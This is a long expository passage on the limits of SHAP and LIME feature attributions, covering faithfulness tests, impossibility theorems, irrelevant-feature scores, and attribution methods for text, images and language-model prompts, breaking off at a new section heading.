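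Retraining the same type of model can be enough to change the order of the features. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports SHAP rankings for 50 models trained on a breast cancer dataset. Two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", swapped order in 48% of comparisons, which is close to chance. Published studies had reported a definite order for such pairs. By contrast, the rankings from the five models in Pratama and Tseng's ensemble were similar, with an average τ of 0.78, so in that case the choice of explanation method affected the order more than the choice of model.

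### Agreement is not proof

SHAP and LIME can agree because both usually ignore correlation between features when they replace values. For the earlier model 3x₁ − 2x₂, with a correlation of 0.99 between the features, marginal SHAP and default LIME agree on the order, the signs and the shares, which are about +60% and −40%. Conditional SHAP, however, gives x₂ a positive score. The agreement between marginal SHAP and LIME doesn't show whether the marginal or the conditional score is right for a reviewer's question.

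Models can also be trained so that explanations of them agree. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained neural networks with a penalty for disagreement between two gradient methods. Agreement also rose for other pairs of methods, including LIME and SHAP, although the penalty didn't involve either. On one dataset, the networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. The training rewarded agreement without checking whether any explanation was correct, though the explanations may be accurate for the new networks. Schwarzschild and colleagues say that greater consensus doesn't inherently make a model more interpretable.

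Disagreement between SHAP and LIME isn't proof of error either, so averaging their scores doesn't cancel out mistakes. In the earlier model f = 3a + b, feature a gets 13% of the total from SHAP and 75% from LIME without bins. The two methods measure different things, and the average of 44% measures neither.

Pratama and Tseng had this problem with their own system, which rescales the SHAP and LIME scores, averages them and passes the top four features to a language model that writes the explanation. They conclude that when the methods agree on which features matter but not on their order, it would be more defensible to combine the lists without ranking the features. This avoids a false order but discards the information in the scores. An analyst who needs both methods can report SHAP and LIME in separate columns, stating for each its units, what it measures and how much it varies between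 random seeds.

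## Testing scores against what the model does

Scores that stay the same on every rerun can still misdescribe the model. Faithfulness is how closely scores match what the model does when its inputs change, so testing it means changing inputs and running the model again. Neither the sum of the SHAP scores nor the fit of LIME's surrogate tests faithfulness, though analysts often offer them as evidence of it.

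### Sums and surrogate fit

SHAP scores are constructed to add up to the prediction minus the base value, so a correct total is not evidence that any individual score is right. The loan applicant in the first section had scores of +11, +6, +2 and −5, which total 14 points. If the same four numbers were assigned in reverse order, with −5 for missed payments and +11 for years as a customer, the total would still be 14. A wrong total does reveal a mistake, such as comparing log-odds scores with a probability.

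LIME's R squared mostly reflects the strongest features. Suppose a model adds 10 points for one feature, 2 for another and 1 for a third, and each is present in half the copies. A surrogate that swaps the two smaller scores still has an R squared of 98%. A good fit doesn't show that the scores are stable either. With three features and four copies, the surrogate has as many coefficients as copies, counting the intercept, so without a ridge penalty it can usually match all four outputs exactly. It could fit another four copies just as well and give quite different scores.

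### Deletion and insertion tests

A deletion test removes features from the instance one at a time, starting with the highest score, and records the prediction after each step. If the scores are faithful, the prediction should fall quickly, and certainly faster than it would with a random order. An insertion test starts with every feature absent and restores them in the same order, so faithful scores should make the prediction rise quickly. Both tests are worth running because they can give different results. In the "1 OR 1" example from the first section, deleting one input changes nothing, while inserting one raises the output to 1.

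The test has to put something in place of a deleted feature, just as the explanation methods do. Suppose a credit model adds half a point of risk per year of age and 4 points per missed payment. An applicant aged 40 with three missed payments gets a prediction of 32%. The average applicant is 38 and has missed half a payment. A method that removes features by setting them to zero scores age at +20 and missed payments at +12. Marginal SHAP compares with the average, so it scores age at +1 and missed payments at +10. The table shows the prediction, in percent, as the test deletes both features:

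| | Delete age first | Delete missed payments first |
|---|---|---|
| Test sets features to zero | 32 → 12 → 0 | 32 → 20 → 0 |
| Test sets features to their averages | 32 → 31 → 21 | 32 → 22 → 21 |

Each method does best on the test that removes features the same way the method does. Han and colleagues' experiment with zeros and random noise showed the same pattern. Neither method is wrong about this applicant, since age contributes 20 points compared with an age of zero and 1 point compared with an age of 38. But nobody applies for a loan at age zero, so the result of the test with zeros also depends on how the model responds to an input unlike its data.

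A deletion result is more convincing if it holds under several rules for replacing the deleted features, including one that none of the competing methods uses. A result from a single rule may only show which method's own rule is most like the test's.

Deletion tests also use only the order of the scores. To check the sizes, an analyst can remove one feature at a time and compare the fall in the prediction with the feature's score. In the three-feature credit example, where the prediction was 41%, the results are:

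| | SHAP score | Fall when removed alone |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 11.5 | 15 |
| Debts | 7 | 11 |
| Income | 2.5 | 4 |

The scores rank the features correctly, but each score is smaller than the fall in output when its feature is removed, even though these are exact Shapley values. The features reinforce one another in this model, and SHAP averages the full effect of each with its weaker effects when other features are absent. In the sickness model, fever scores +1 but removing it raises the output by 3, so even the sign differs. A mismatch in this check can come from interactions as well as errors, so it doesn't prove that the explainer is broken, but it does mean a reviewer can't read the score as the effect of removing the feature.

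### Models with known workings

Analysts can also test the scores on a model whose workings they already know. Ribeiro and colleagues did this when they checked whether LIME found the words that a sparse text classifier used. But knowing a model's formula doesn't settle what the scores should be. For the earlier model f = 3a + b, SHAP and LIME without bins gave different scores, and both were right. If a benchmark uses one set as the correct answer, the other will be counted as a failure.

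Some checks avoid this dispute. Marginal SHAP and LIME should both give a score of zero, apart from sampling noise, to a feature that isn't in the model's formula. If the model has few features, an analyst can also calculate the exact Shapley values by going through every coalition of features, then compare them with the software's estimates.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, made this comparison for all 3,200 possible inputs to six small decision trees, each with 6 to 10 yes/no features. The SHAP library ranked the features in exactly the right order for 113 inputs, or 3.5%. For about 30% of inputs, it put more than eight pairs of features in the wrong order, out of at most 45 pairs.

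They conclude that the SHAP library is flawed as a tool for measuring importance, which is a stronger claim than the counts support. With ten features, KernelSHAP can evaluate every coalition, so if they used it, the errors probably came from the sample of background rows. Simple yes/no models also tend to give several features equal or nearly equal exact scores, so a tiny error can reorder them. Counting misordered pairs gives a swap between 0.250 and 0.249 the same weight as a swap between 0.5 and 0. Still, the result is a good reason to try an explainer on a small model with known scores before trusting its rankings on a large one.

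### Direct what-if changes

Reviewers often want to know what would happen to the prediction if an input changed. The simplest way to find out is to change the input and run the model. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) worked out how many runs it takes to find out whether the model responds to a feature at all near the instance.

Suppose the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, and the reviewer wants to detect a change of at least ε somewhere in a range of width δ. The narrowest bump that reaches a height of ε rises and falls at the maximum slope, so it is 2ε/L wide. A run at a random point in the range hits it with probability 2ε/(Lδ), and n runs find it with probability

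1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

The test never gives a false alarm, because a model that ignores the feature never changes its output. Suppose the predicted risk can change by at most 2 points per €1,000 of income, and the reviewer wants to detect a change of 1 point within a range of €10,000. Each run then has a 10% chance of detecting the change, so 22 runs are enough for a 90% chance overall and 44 for 99%. Twelve evenly spaced values, including both ends of the range, are certain to detect it.

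The number of runs needed grows quickly when several features change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect a 1% change in the output from a 5% change in the inputs more than 90% of the time. The formula also doesn't apply to decision trees, because their output jumps at each split. For a tree, the reviewer can instead read off the split points and test a value on each side.

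A what-if change to one feature can produce an input unlike the data if a correlated feature stays fixed, so it may make more sense to change both. Changing one feature at a time also misses cases like "1 OR 1", where the output stays the same because either feature is enough on its own. But the result needs no theory to interpret, since it is the model's output for that input. This matters most when the reviewer has reason to distrust the supplier, because a developer can design a model to give harmless-looking SHAP and LIME explanations.

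### The impossibility theorem

In a 2024 PNAS paper, Bilodeau and colleagues found that some explanation methods can be no better than random guessing at revealing how a model behaves near an instance. They therefore recommend querying the model directly.

The theorem imagines a user who sees only the scores and has to choose between two possible behaviours, such as "risk rises with income near this applicant" and "risk falls with income near this applicant". Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models that rise, that the user correctly answers "rises". Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models that fall, that the user correctly answers "falls". The theorem says that

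specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the scores and answers "falls" 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, which already meets this limit. This is what "no better than random guessing" refers to. It describes the worst case over a large class of models, so it doesn't mean that half of all real explanations are wrong.

The theorem covers methods with two properties. Completeness is the same as local accuracy, so the scores must add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. Linearity means that if the model only adds up a separate effect for each feature, each score depends only on that feature's own effect. There are also two assumptions about the setting:

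- The feature can take a range of values around the instance, and some of the background data lie outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of ordinary size meet this condition, but linear regressions don't.

A small example shows why the theorem holds. Three models predict an applicant's risk, in percent, from income alone. The applicant earns €28,000, and the two people in the background data earn €20,000 and €40,000.

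| Income | €20,000 | €26,000 | €28,000 | €30,000 | €40,000 | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 10 | +10 |
| Model B | 10 | 21 | 20 | 19 | 10 | +10 |
| Model C | 30 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 30 | −10 |

The score is the prediction of 20 minus the average output for the two background incomes. Models A and B get the same score but respond to a pay rise in opposite ways. Models A and C behave identically near the applicant but get opposite scores. The score depends on the model's output far from the applicant, which in a flexible model can take any value without affecting its output nearby.

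Marginal SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that averages the model's slopes between a reference input and the instance. The theorem doesn't cover conditional SHAP, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for it. It doesn't cover LIME either, because LIME's scores don't have to add up to anything. Default LIME is still unsafe for this purpose, because it averages the output over the applicant's whole income bin. Its scores therefore can't distinguish a rising model from a falling one if both have the same averages in every bin.

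This result is more specific than Han and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem because the explanation fails in the neighbourhood of the instance itself. Under the theorem, an explanation fails in some neighbourhood, but that neighbourhood may be far from the instance.

The theorem matters more if ordinary models resemble the awkward ones in its proof. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that they do. The first is an analysis of one-feature models of the form axⁿ − x, in which a varies at random. For suitable background data, the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope more than a quarter of the time. For n = 2, they disagree between 29% and 31% of the time. Always guessing that the output is falling would be wrong for 31% of these models, so the score is barely more accurate than that guess.

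They also trained ten neural networks on each of five tables and three image datasets. For 20 instances per dataset, they tested whether each method's scores could predict if raising a feature by up to 10% of its range would increase the output more than lowering it would. SHAP was close to guessing in almost every case. LIME and two gradient methods did much better on some of the tables, but none of the methods worked well on images. The LIME they tested drew its copies from a narrow region around the instance, so its result doesn't apply to the library's default settings for tables.

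The experiment is somewhat unfair to SHAP because it judged direction from the score alone. In a linear model, the sign of a SHAP score depends on which side of the average the applicant is on, so the slope can't be determined from the sign alone. A reviewer would normally know which side that is, and dividing the score by the applicant's difference from the average then gives the exact slope. The theorem avoids this problem because it fixes the instance and the background data in advance.

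In fairness to SHAP, its scores are defined by the gap between a prediction and the average, and aren't meant to describe what happens near the instance. But people don't always use them that way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, because it needs features with more than a few possible values and a trial either applies a criterion or doesn't. But positive and negative effects can still cancel to zero.

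Another theorem concerns rankings across several models. *The Attribution Impossibility* proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete (meaning that it orders every pair of features) at once. The proof checker Lean has verified a version of the proof. If two equally good models rely on different members of a correlated pair, a faithful ranking must put a different feature first for each model, while a stable ranking must keep the same order for both. The only way to avoid this conflict is to leave the pair tied, which makes the ranking incomplete. The theorem matters to someone who wants a ranking that stays the same after retraining, but a ranking can still be faithful to the one model that a bank actually uses.

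### Irrelevant features with high scores

Another criticism of SHAP is that it gives credit to features that play no part in a prediction. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) start from minimal sets of feature values that guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise.

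*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two features. All four combinations of their values are equally likely, and the instance being explained is the last row.

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The output is 1 whenever x₁ is 1, so x₁ guarantees the prediction by itself and x₂ is irrelevant. To get the SHAP scores, average the output over the rows that match the known values:

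| Known features | v |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.75 |
| x₁ | 1 |
| x₂ | 1.25 |
| Both | 1 |

Feature x₁ adds 0.25 if it comes first and subtracts 0.25 if it comes second, so its score is 0. The irrelevant feature, x₂, adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its score is +0.25.

Default LIME also ranks x₂ first, with scores of about +0.28 for x₁ and +0.78 for x₂. As the kernel width shrinks, the scores approach −0.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, which correctly describe the effect of changing one input at this instance. Two what-if runs would confirm this, since changing x₁ raises the output from 1 to 1.5 and changing x₂ leaves it at 1.

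The problem also occurs in models that output classes instead of numbers. Marques-Silva and Huang's own example is a decision tree with four yes/no features and two classes, where the irrelevant feature scores 0.17 and each of the three relevant ones scores −0.12. They also checked all 65,534 non-constant yes/no functions of four variables. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature had a larger score than a relevant one, ignoring signs, for at least one input. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such functions also exist with arbitrarily many variables.

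The 61.7% figure makes the problem look more common than it is, because each function has 16 inputs and a function counts if even one of them gives a bad result. By the paper's figures, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one in at most 10% of individual cases and ranked first in at most 0.2%. Most of these functions are also arbitrary tables of zeros and ones, and it isn't clear how often trained models behave like them.

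Huang and Marques-Silva acknowledge the possible reply that some explanation methods aim to rank features, not to pick out the relevant ones. They answer that Štrumbelj and Kononenko promised a contribution of zero for any feature with no influence on the prediction.

The disagreement is about what "influence" means. While x₁ is 1, x₂ has no effect on the output. When x₁ is 0, x₂ moves the output by 2, and half of the background cases have x₁ = 0. SHAP averages over those cases as well, so +0.25 is correct under SHAP's definition. If every background case had x₁ = 1, x₂ would score zero. The example therefore refutes the common reading that a high score means the feature mattered for this particular prediction.

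Kumar and colleagues object that SHAP compares a prediction with an average that may not be relevant to the user's question. An analyst can address this similarly, by choosing background data that match the question, such as applicants who got the loan. Their example of a feature with a positive score at the top of a curve is harder to fix this way, so the reviewer has to vary the feature and see how the prediction changes.

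A more ambitious reply is to change the scores. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, blame the value function rather than Shapley's formula. *The Explanation Game* (2025) computes corrected scores with a value function modelled on voting, which gives a coalition of features 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature example, x₁ then scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. An irrelevant feature always scores 0, because a coalition that doesn't guarantee the prediction still doesn't when that feature is added.

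The 2024 paper also proposes a small change to the SHAP library that removes some of the failures while barely increasing running time. Recoding the model's output can have a similar effect. If the model returns 1 when its prediction matches the one for the instance being explained and 0 otherwise, ordinary SHAP gives x₁ a score of 0.5 and x₂ a score of 0.

Corrected scores add up to 1 rather than to the gap between the prediction and the average, so they don't show how far or in which direction a feature moved the prediction. They can also hide differences in how much features affect the prediction. Suppose each of a credit model's four features could noticeably change the predicted risk by itself. The prediction is then guaranteed only when all four are fixed, so each feature scores 1/4, whether it can move the risk by 40 points or by 2. Explaining the decision to approve or reject, instead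 of the risk, reduces this problem. The guarantee also has to hold for every possible combination of values, including ones that real data hardly ever contain, and checking it can take far too long for a complex model. Corrected scores seem most useful for small models with yes/no decisions, when a reviewer wants to know which features could have made a difference at all.

### Are top-scored features necessary or sufficient?

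A feature is either relevant or not, but one can also measure how often its value is necessary or sufficient. A value is necessary if changing it alone changes the predicted class, and sufficient if keeping it fixed preserves that class however the other features change.

*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how necessity and sufficiency differ from importance scores. A model approves a case if 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5, where both features lie between 0 and 1. For a case with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the total is 0.55. Lowering x₁ to 0.88 reverses the decision, and so does lowering x₂ to 0.49. Both values are therefore necessary, and neither is sufficient. If the background values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the SHAP scores are 0.68 for x₁ and 0.29 for x₂. Someone who looked only at the top feature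 would miss that changing x₂ can also reverse the decision.

One study tested LIME and SHAP on 200 cases from each of three datasets about income and credit. To measure necessity, the researchers let a search algorithm change only one of the three top-ranked features and counted how often it found inputs with a different predicted class. To measure sufficiency, they held that feature fixed, let the algorithm change everything else, and recorded how much its success rate dropped.

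On the 20-feature German credit data, no top-ranked feature reached a necessity of 50%, and many were below 30%. Changing the features outside the top three could change the prediction almost 100% of the time. Sufficiency was close to zero on two of the datasets. On the third, where a loan grade assigned by the lender dominated the predictions, it stayed below 20% with the main search algorithm. Higher-ranked features were still generally more necessary, with one exception in LIME's rankings for the income data.

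Some of these figures make LIME and SHAP look worse than they should. The comparison on the German data is between one feature and the other 17 together, so it is unsurprising that the 17 did better. The search also had to find up to eight different inputs per case, and changing a yes/no feature alone can supply at most one of them. Low sufficiency is also to be expected for any model that uses several features. Holding a top-ranked feature fixed was rarely enough to keep the prediction the same, but this doesn't show that LIME or SHAP ranked the wrong features first.

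*A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability* (Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues, 2025; published in *Geophysics* and online in February 2026) applies the same ideas to oil and gas exploration. The researchers trained four models to predict from 35 attributes whether a drilling prospect contains hydrocarbons. The models were right about 73% to 75% of the time on 101 test cases. To measure sufficiency, the researchers copied a feature's value from one case into cases with the opposite prediction and counted how often the prediction changed to that of the first case.

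They expected higher-ranked features to be both more necessary and more sufficient. SHAP's rankings matched the order of sufficiency for all four models, but for two of the models, the second-ranked feature was more necessary than the first with both LIME and SHAP.

The two failures out of four are weaker evidence than they seem, because the two models involved are nearly the same. One is a naive Bayes classifier, and the other is a vote among three models in which naive Bayes has five of the seven votes. The study also scored each rank by the average overall necessity of the features that held it, rather than their necessity in the case being explained. For naive Bayes, SHAP put the same feature first in 71 of the 101 cases and one other feature second in 50, so the reversal may reflect a single pair of features. A reviewer can check more directly whether the top feature was necessary for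 a particular prediction by changing that feature and rerunning the model.

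## Scores for text, images and language models

In a table, the columns are the features to score, and other rows supply replacement values for absent features. With text or an image, the analyst first has to choose the units to score, such as tokens (the words or pieces of words that a language model reads), whole sentences or patches of an image. Replacement values are also harder to find. The fourth word of a review, for example, has no obvious substitute in other reviews, so the explainer deletes it or replaces it with a placeholder or another word.

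### One sentence, two ways to remove a word

Suppose a model estimates the probability that a restaurant review is positive, and the review is "The food was not good". To keep the arithmetic short, only "not" and "good" can be absent. The outputs are illustrative:

| Words present | Deletion | Mask token |
|---|---|---|
| Both | The food was not good: 10% | The food was not good: 10% |
| Only "good" | The food was good: 90% | The food was (mask) good: 80% |
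| Only "not" | The food was not: 30% | The food was not (mask): 44% |
| Neither | The food was: 50% | The food was (mask) (mask): 60% |

For LIME, assume that all four versions are equally frequent and that each missing word halves a version's weight. The scores, in percentage points, are:

| | "not" | "good" |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, deletion | −50 | +10 |
| SHAP, mask token | −43 | −7 |
| LIME, deletion | −60 | 0 |
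| LIME, mask token | −52 | −16 |

The score for "good" can be positive, negative or zero, even though the model and the sentence stay the same. In both columns of outputs, "good" raises the probability when "not" is absent and lowers it when "not" is present. SHAP and LIME weight those two effects differently. Replacing a word with the mask token instead of deleting it also changes the size of the effects, because "not (mask)" could still be "not bad", while "The food was not" reads like a complaint.

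Libraries differ in whether they delete or mask words. The text sampler in ELI5, a Python library, deletes words by default, and a setting decides whether it removes every copy of a word or just one. LIME in ferret, a library for explaining language models, masks words by default. According to SHAP's documentation, its text tool uses the mask token of the model's tokenizer, or "..." if there is none. It makes only one masked text per coalition, so any unusual effect of the placeholder on the model's output is not averaged out.

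### Placeholders that the model never learned

Deleting a word moves every later word to a new position and can change how the text splits into tokens, as *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) points out. The paper's faithfulness test instead keeps the text unchanged and blocks the model's attention to the chosen tokens.

Placeholders can also change how the input is split into tokens. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) describes this in DNABERT-2, a model that reads DNA in chunks of varying length. Replacing 20 to 50 letters with the placeholder N increased the number of tokens by 28% to 67%, so a deletion test measured the effect of a longer input as well as the effect of losing those letters.

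Mask tokens work best for models that learned to fill in hidden words during training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a mask token for this reason, and notes that autoregressive models, which write text one token at a time, have no trained equivalent. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) argues that a mask token removes a word's meaning without creating inputs unlike the training data. That seems doubtful for a model that has rarely seen the token, which might treat it as a typing error or a blank to fill in. An analyst can check by repeating the explanation with words deleted instead of masked, and again with a different placeholder.

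Images have a similar problem, which *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) calls missingness bias. In its example, reproduced in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a standard image classifier labeled an image of a flatworm "crossword puzzle" after patches were removed. Scores based on such outputs partly reflect how the pattern of missing squares affects the model. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, can skip the missing ones, and this reduced the bias more than blacking them out. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) reduces the bias in existing models with a linear correction to their logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities. Many commercial language models don't provide logits, so the correction isn't available for them.

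### How the cut decides what can get credit

For images, LIME usually groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into superpixels and gives each superpixel one score. Suppose a serial number adds 40 points to a prediction, but only when all of it is visible. If the number is split into four superpixels, SHAP gives each of them 10 points, and a logo worth 15 points ranks first. If the number is grouped with a large area of background, the score doesn't show which part of the superpixel mattered.

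In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) compared ways of dividing scanned invoices, budgets and forms into regions. They used two superpixel algorithms (Quickshift and SLIC), rectangles around each piece of text, and plain grids. Earlier work had shown that classifiers trained on this collection often rely on identification codes printed on the pages, so they checked 60 documents for these codes. With text boxes, LIME ranked the code first in 15 documents. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39.

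This is good evidence that superpixels can hide a shortcut, but it doesn't show how often they do. The comparison used only documents where text boxes had revealed the code, so it left out any where only SLIC would have revealed it.

How the page was divided into regions also affected stability. The average rank correlation between reruns was 0.43 for Quickshift, 0.79 for SLIC, 0.93 for text boxes and 0.98 for a four-by-four grid. The grid ignores the content of the page, so its stability probably comes from having only 16 scores to estimate. Text boxes did best on the insertion test, scoring 0.76 against 0.37 for SLIC, but adding the rest of the page as one extra region lowered their score to 0.18. Their advantage therefore depends heavily on how the test treats the background.

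*Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) also found that the highlighted areas varied strongly with the segmentation algorithm. *LIMEcraft* (2021) lets users outline regions themselves, such as a skin lesion. This helps them test a particular suspicion, but they are unlikely to outline a flaw they haven't thought of.

By default, LIME's image tool segments the image with a random seed, so two runs may divide it into different superpixels. Its display function defaults to showing only the five superpixels that most strongly support the class, which hides any evidence against that class.

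### Scores for pairs of words

Neighbouring words are an extreme case of dependence between features. After "San" in an address, the next word is very often "Francisco". If the explainer removes "Francisco" and fills the gap with the most likely word, it restores "Francisco", so the output doesn't change and the word scores about zero. If it inserts a random word instead, the model receives an unnatural phrase such as "San sandwich". *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) treats an absent prompt token as if it could be any token in the vocabulary.

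SHAP's partition method avoids some of these broken phrases by arranging the tokens in a hierarchy and computing Owen values. According to SHAP's documentation, the total credit for a tightly linked group then doesn't depend on how the model's output changes when the group is broken up. The scores within the group still depend on those changes.

Single-word scores also hide effects that words have only in combination. An interaction score measures such an effect directly. For words i and j, and a set T of other words that are present, it is

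v(T, i and j) − v(T, i) − v(T, j) + v(T)

When words are deleted from the restaurant review, the interaction is 10 − 30 − 90 + 50 = −60 points. Alone, "not" lowers the probability by 20 points and "good" raises it by 40, so without an interaction the full sentence would get 70% instead of 10%. SHAP splits the missing 60 points equally between the two words, which changes the score for "not" from −20 to −50 and the score for "good" from +40 to +10. With the mask token instead of deletion, the interaction is −54, so it changes much less than the score for "good", which switches sign.

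A longer text has many possible sets T, and interaction scores differ in how they average over them. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) adds the words in random orders and takes T to be the words that come before both members of the pair. In a model trained on film reviews, the interaction for the negation in "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed" was 78% of the total change in output.

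An older measure, the Shapley interaction index, can give larger scores than the Shapley-Taylor index. For the earlier fraud model, which adds 12 points only when three conditions all hold, Shapley-Taylor gives each pair of conditions 4 points, for a total of 12, while the older index gives each pair 6, for a total of 18. But *Faith-Shap* (2022), which proposes a third index, objects that Shapley-Taylor's scores for single words only compare a one-word text with an empty one. Because the scores depend on the index, a report should state which one was used.

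### Turning an answer into a number

SHAP and LIME need a numerical output, but a chatbot returns text. For classification, analysts can use the probability of a class. For a free-text answer, they usually use the likelihood of the original answer. They keep that answer fixed, remove parts of the prompt, and add up or average the log probabilities that the model assigns to the answer's tokens.

Suppose the model answers a question about a contract in ten tokens, one of which is "30", the notice period in days. Masking the relevant clause cuts the probability of "30" from 80% to 20%, so its log probability falls by 1.39. If the other tokens' probabilities don't change, the average log probability across all ten falls by only 0.14. Scoring just the tokens that matter avoids this dilution. *DeltaTrace* (2026) lets the analyst choose such a span, and its token scores add up to the change in the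 span's log probability. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) calculates separate Shapley scores for each output token of models that answer questions about images. This can reveal an answer that starts from the image but drifts towards what the model would have written without it.

When a provider returns only text, the analyst has to generate a new answer for each altered prompt and measure its similarity to the original answer. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) deletes parts of the prompt and compares answers by the words they share, giving rarer words more weight. Comparing words can miss a reversal of meaning. "The clause is enforceable" and "The clause is not enforceable" have a similarity of 0.89 on plain word counts. A correct paraphrase can also score zero if it shares no words with the original answer.

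Despite the name, TokenSHAP's scores aren't Shapley values. Its algorithm subtracts the average similarity without a token from the average similarity with it, giving every sampled combination equal weight. With enough samples, the result comes close to the Banzhaf value. In a test with random words inserted into prompts, real words scored 0.033 higher than inserted ones on average. Randomly assigned scores, which can't distinguish the two kinds of word, gave a gap of 0.017, so about half of TokenSHAP's gap could be chance.

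*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways of turning a model's answers into numbers. Explanations based on log probability performed well whichever measure was used to evaluate them, so the researchers recommend using log probability when it is available. The 88 practitioners in their user study, however, thought explanations based on similarity of meaning were more faithful. As the researchers acknowledge, the participants were judging how faithful the explanations looked, so the log-probability result deserves more weight.

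### Fewer calls to the model

Each altered prompt requires a call to the model, which can be slow and expensive. MExGen, a framework by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, reduces the number of calls by scoring sentences first and then splitting only the most important ones into phrases or words. For a prompt with 40 sentences of 20 words each, at ten calls per unit, scoring every word would take 8,000 calls. Scoring the sentences takes 400 calls. Splitting the top two into words leaves 38 sentences and 40 words to score, which takes another 780 calls, for a total of 1,180.

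MExGen also restricts which units change together. Its SHAP-style version removes only units close to the one being scored, and its LIME-style version removes only a few at a time. Both restrictions keep the number of model calls proportional to the number of units, but the SHAP-style version can miss a link between distant sentences.

To test the rankings, the researchers removed up to 20% of the tokens, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured the change in output. For one model's news summaries, both versions scored 14.7, against 10.7 for SHAP's partition method. The simplest method, which ranks units by removing them one at a time, scored 14.1. It did clearly worse on a larger summarisation model, but it takes so little computation that it is worth running first.

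Interaction scores need more calls to the model. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) assumes that only a few groups of words matter. It writes the model's output as a sum of terms, one per group, and each term's sign depends on whether an odd or even number of the group's words is masked. SPEX chooses its masks with an error-correcting code, the kind used to recover messages from noisy channels, so it can find the large terms without trying every group. It handles about 1,000 features, whereas earlier interaction methods could handle only about 20.

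With 100 features, SPEX still needs about 20,000 calls to the model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut this roughly tenfold with *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large group of words matters, its smaller subgroups usually do too. Boosted trees learn such patterns well, so ProxySPEX fits boosted trees to the model's outputs on randomly masked prompts and extracts the interactions from the trees. On four datasets of text and captioned images, it predicted the outputs for new random masks about 15% to 25% better than the Lasso, a linear method.

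That test favours interaction methods over SHAP, whose scores aren't designed to predict outputs for random masks. Random masking also hides about half the words, so it reveals little about small changes to the prompt. The removal test is more relevant to a reviewer, and the features ProxySPEX picked also changed the output more in that test than those the Lasso picked. The generative models in these tests were small, with 8 billion parameters, so the savings may differ for the largest current models.

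Kang and colleagues also compared SPEX's interactions with the sentences that people had marked as necessary for answering a question. SPEX recovered more of these sentences than rival interaction methods. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) argues that the human labels only list the necessary sentences, so they can't confirm that the model combined the facts as an interaction suggests.

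### What the scores reveal about an answer

These scores show which parts of a prompt an answer depends on when they are removed in a particular way, but not how the model computed the answer. Butler and colleagues make the same distinction, describing ProxySPEX as a first step towards studying a model's internal mechanisms.

In one example, Kang and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, about a runaway trolley heading away from five people, so there was no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the famous version of the puzzle, in which the trolley is heading towards the people. That is plausible, but the interaction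 only shows that the four words together pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Rewording the puzzle without them would test that explanation better.

Some language models write out their reasoning before answering. If the analyst keeps the original reasoning in place and scores only the final answer, the model can often produce the answer from the reasoning alone. The prompt then gets low scores, even if all the reasoning came from it. *DeltaTrace* can avoid this by scoring the reasoning and the answer together.

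A model may also answer from memory and ignore the passages in its prompt. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adapts several scoring methods to detect this. One, based on TokenShapley, compares the model's internal representations of the answer and the passages. With k passages, it labels a passage as used if that passage has at least 1/k of the total score. The shares add up to 1, so the method always labels at least one passage as used, even when the answer came entirely from memory. A simpler check is to remove all the passages and ask again. If the answer stays the same, the model can produce it without them.

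## Deciding what the scores can be used for

Reviewers want explanations for different reasons, and a score that answers one question can mislead someone who has another in mind.

### Does the model use this feature?

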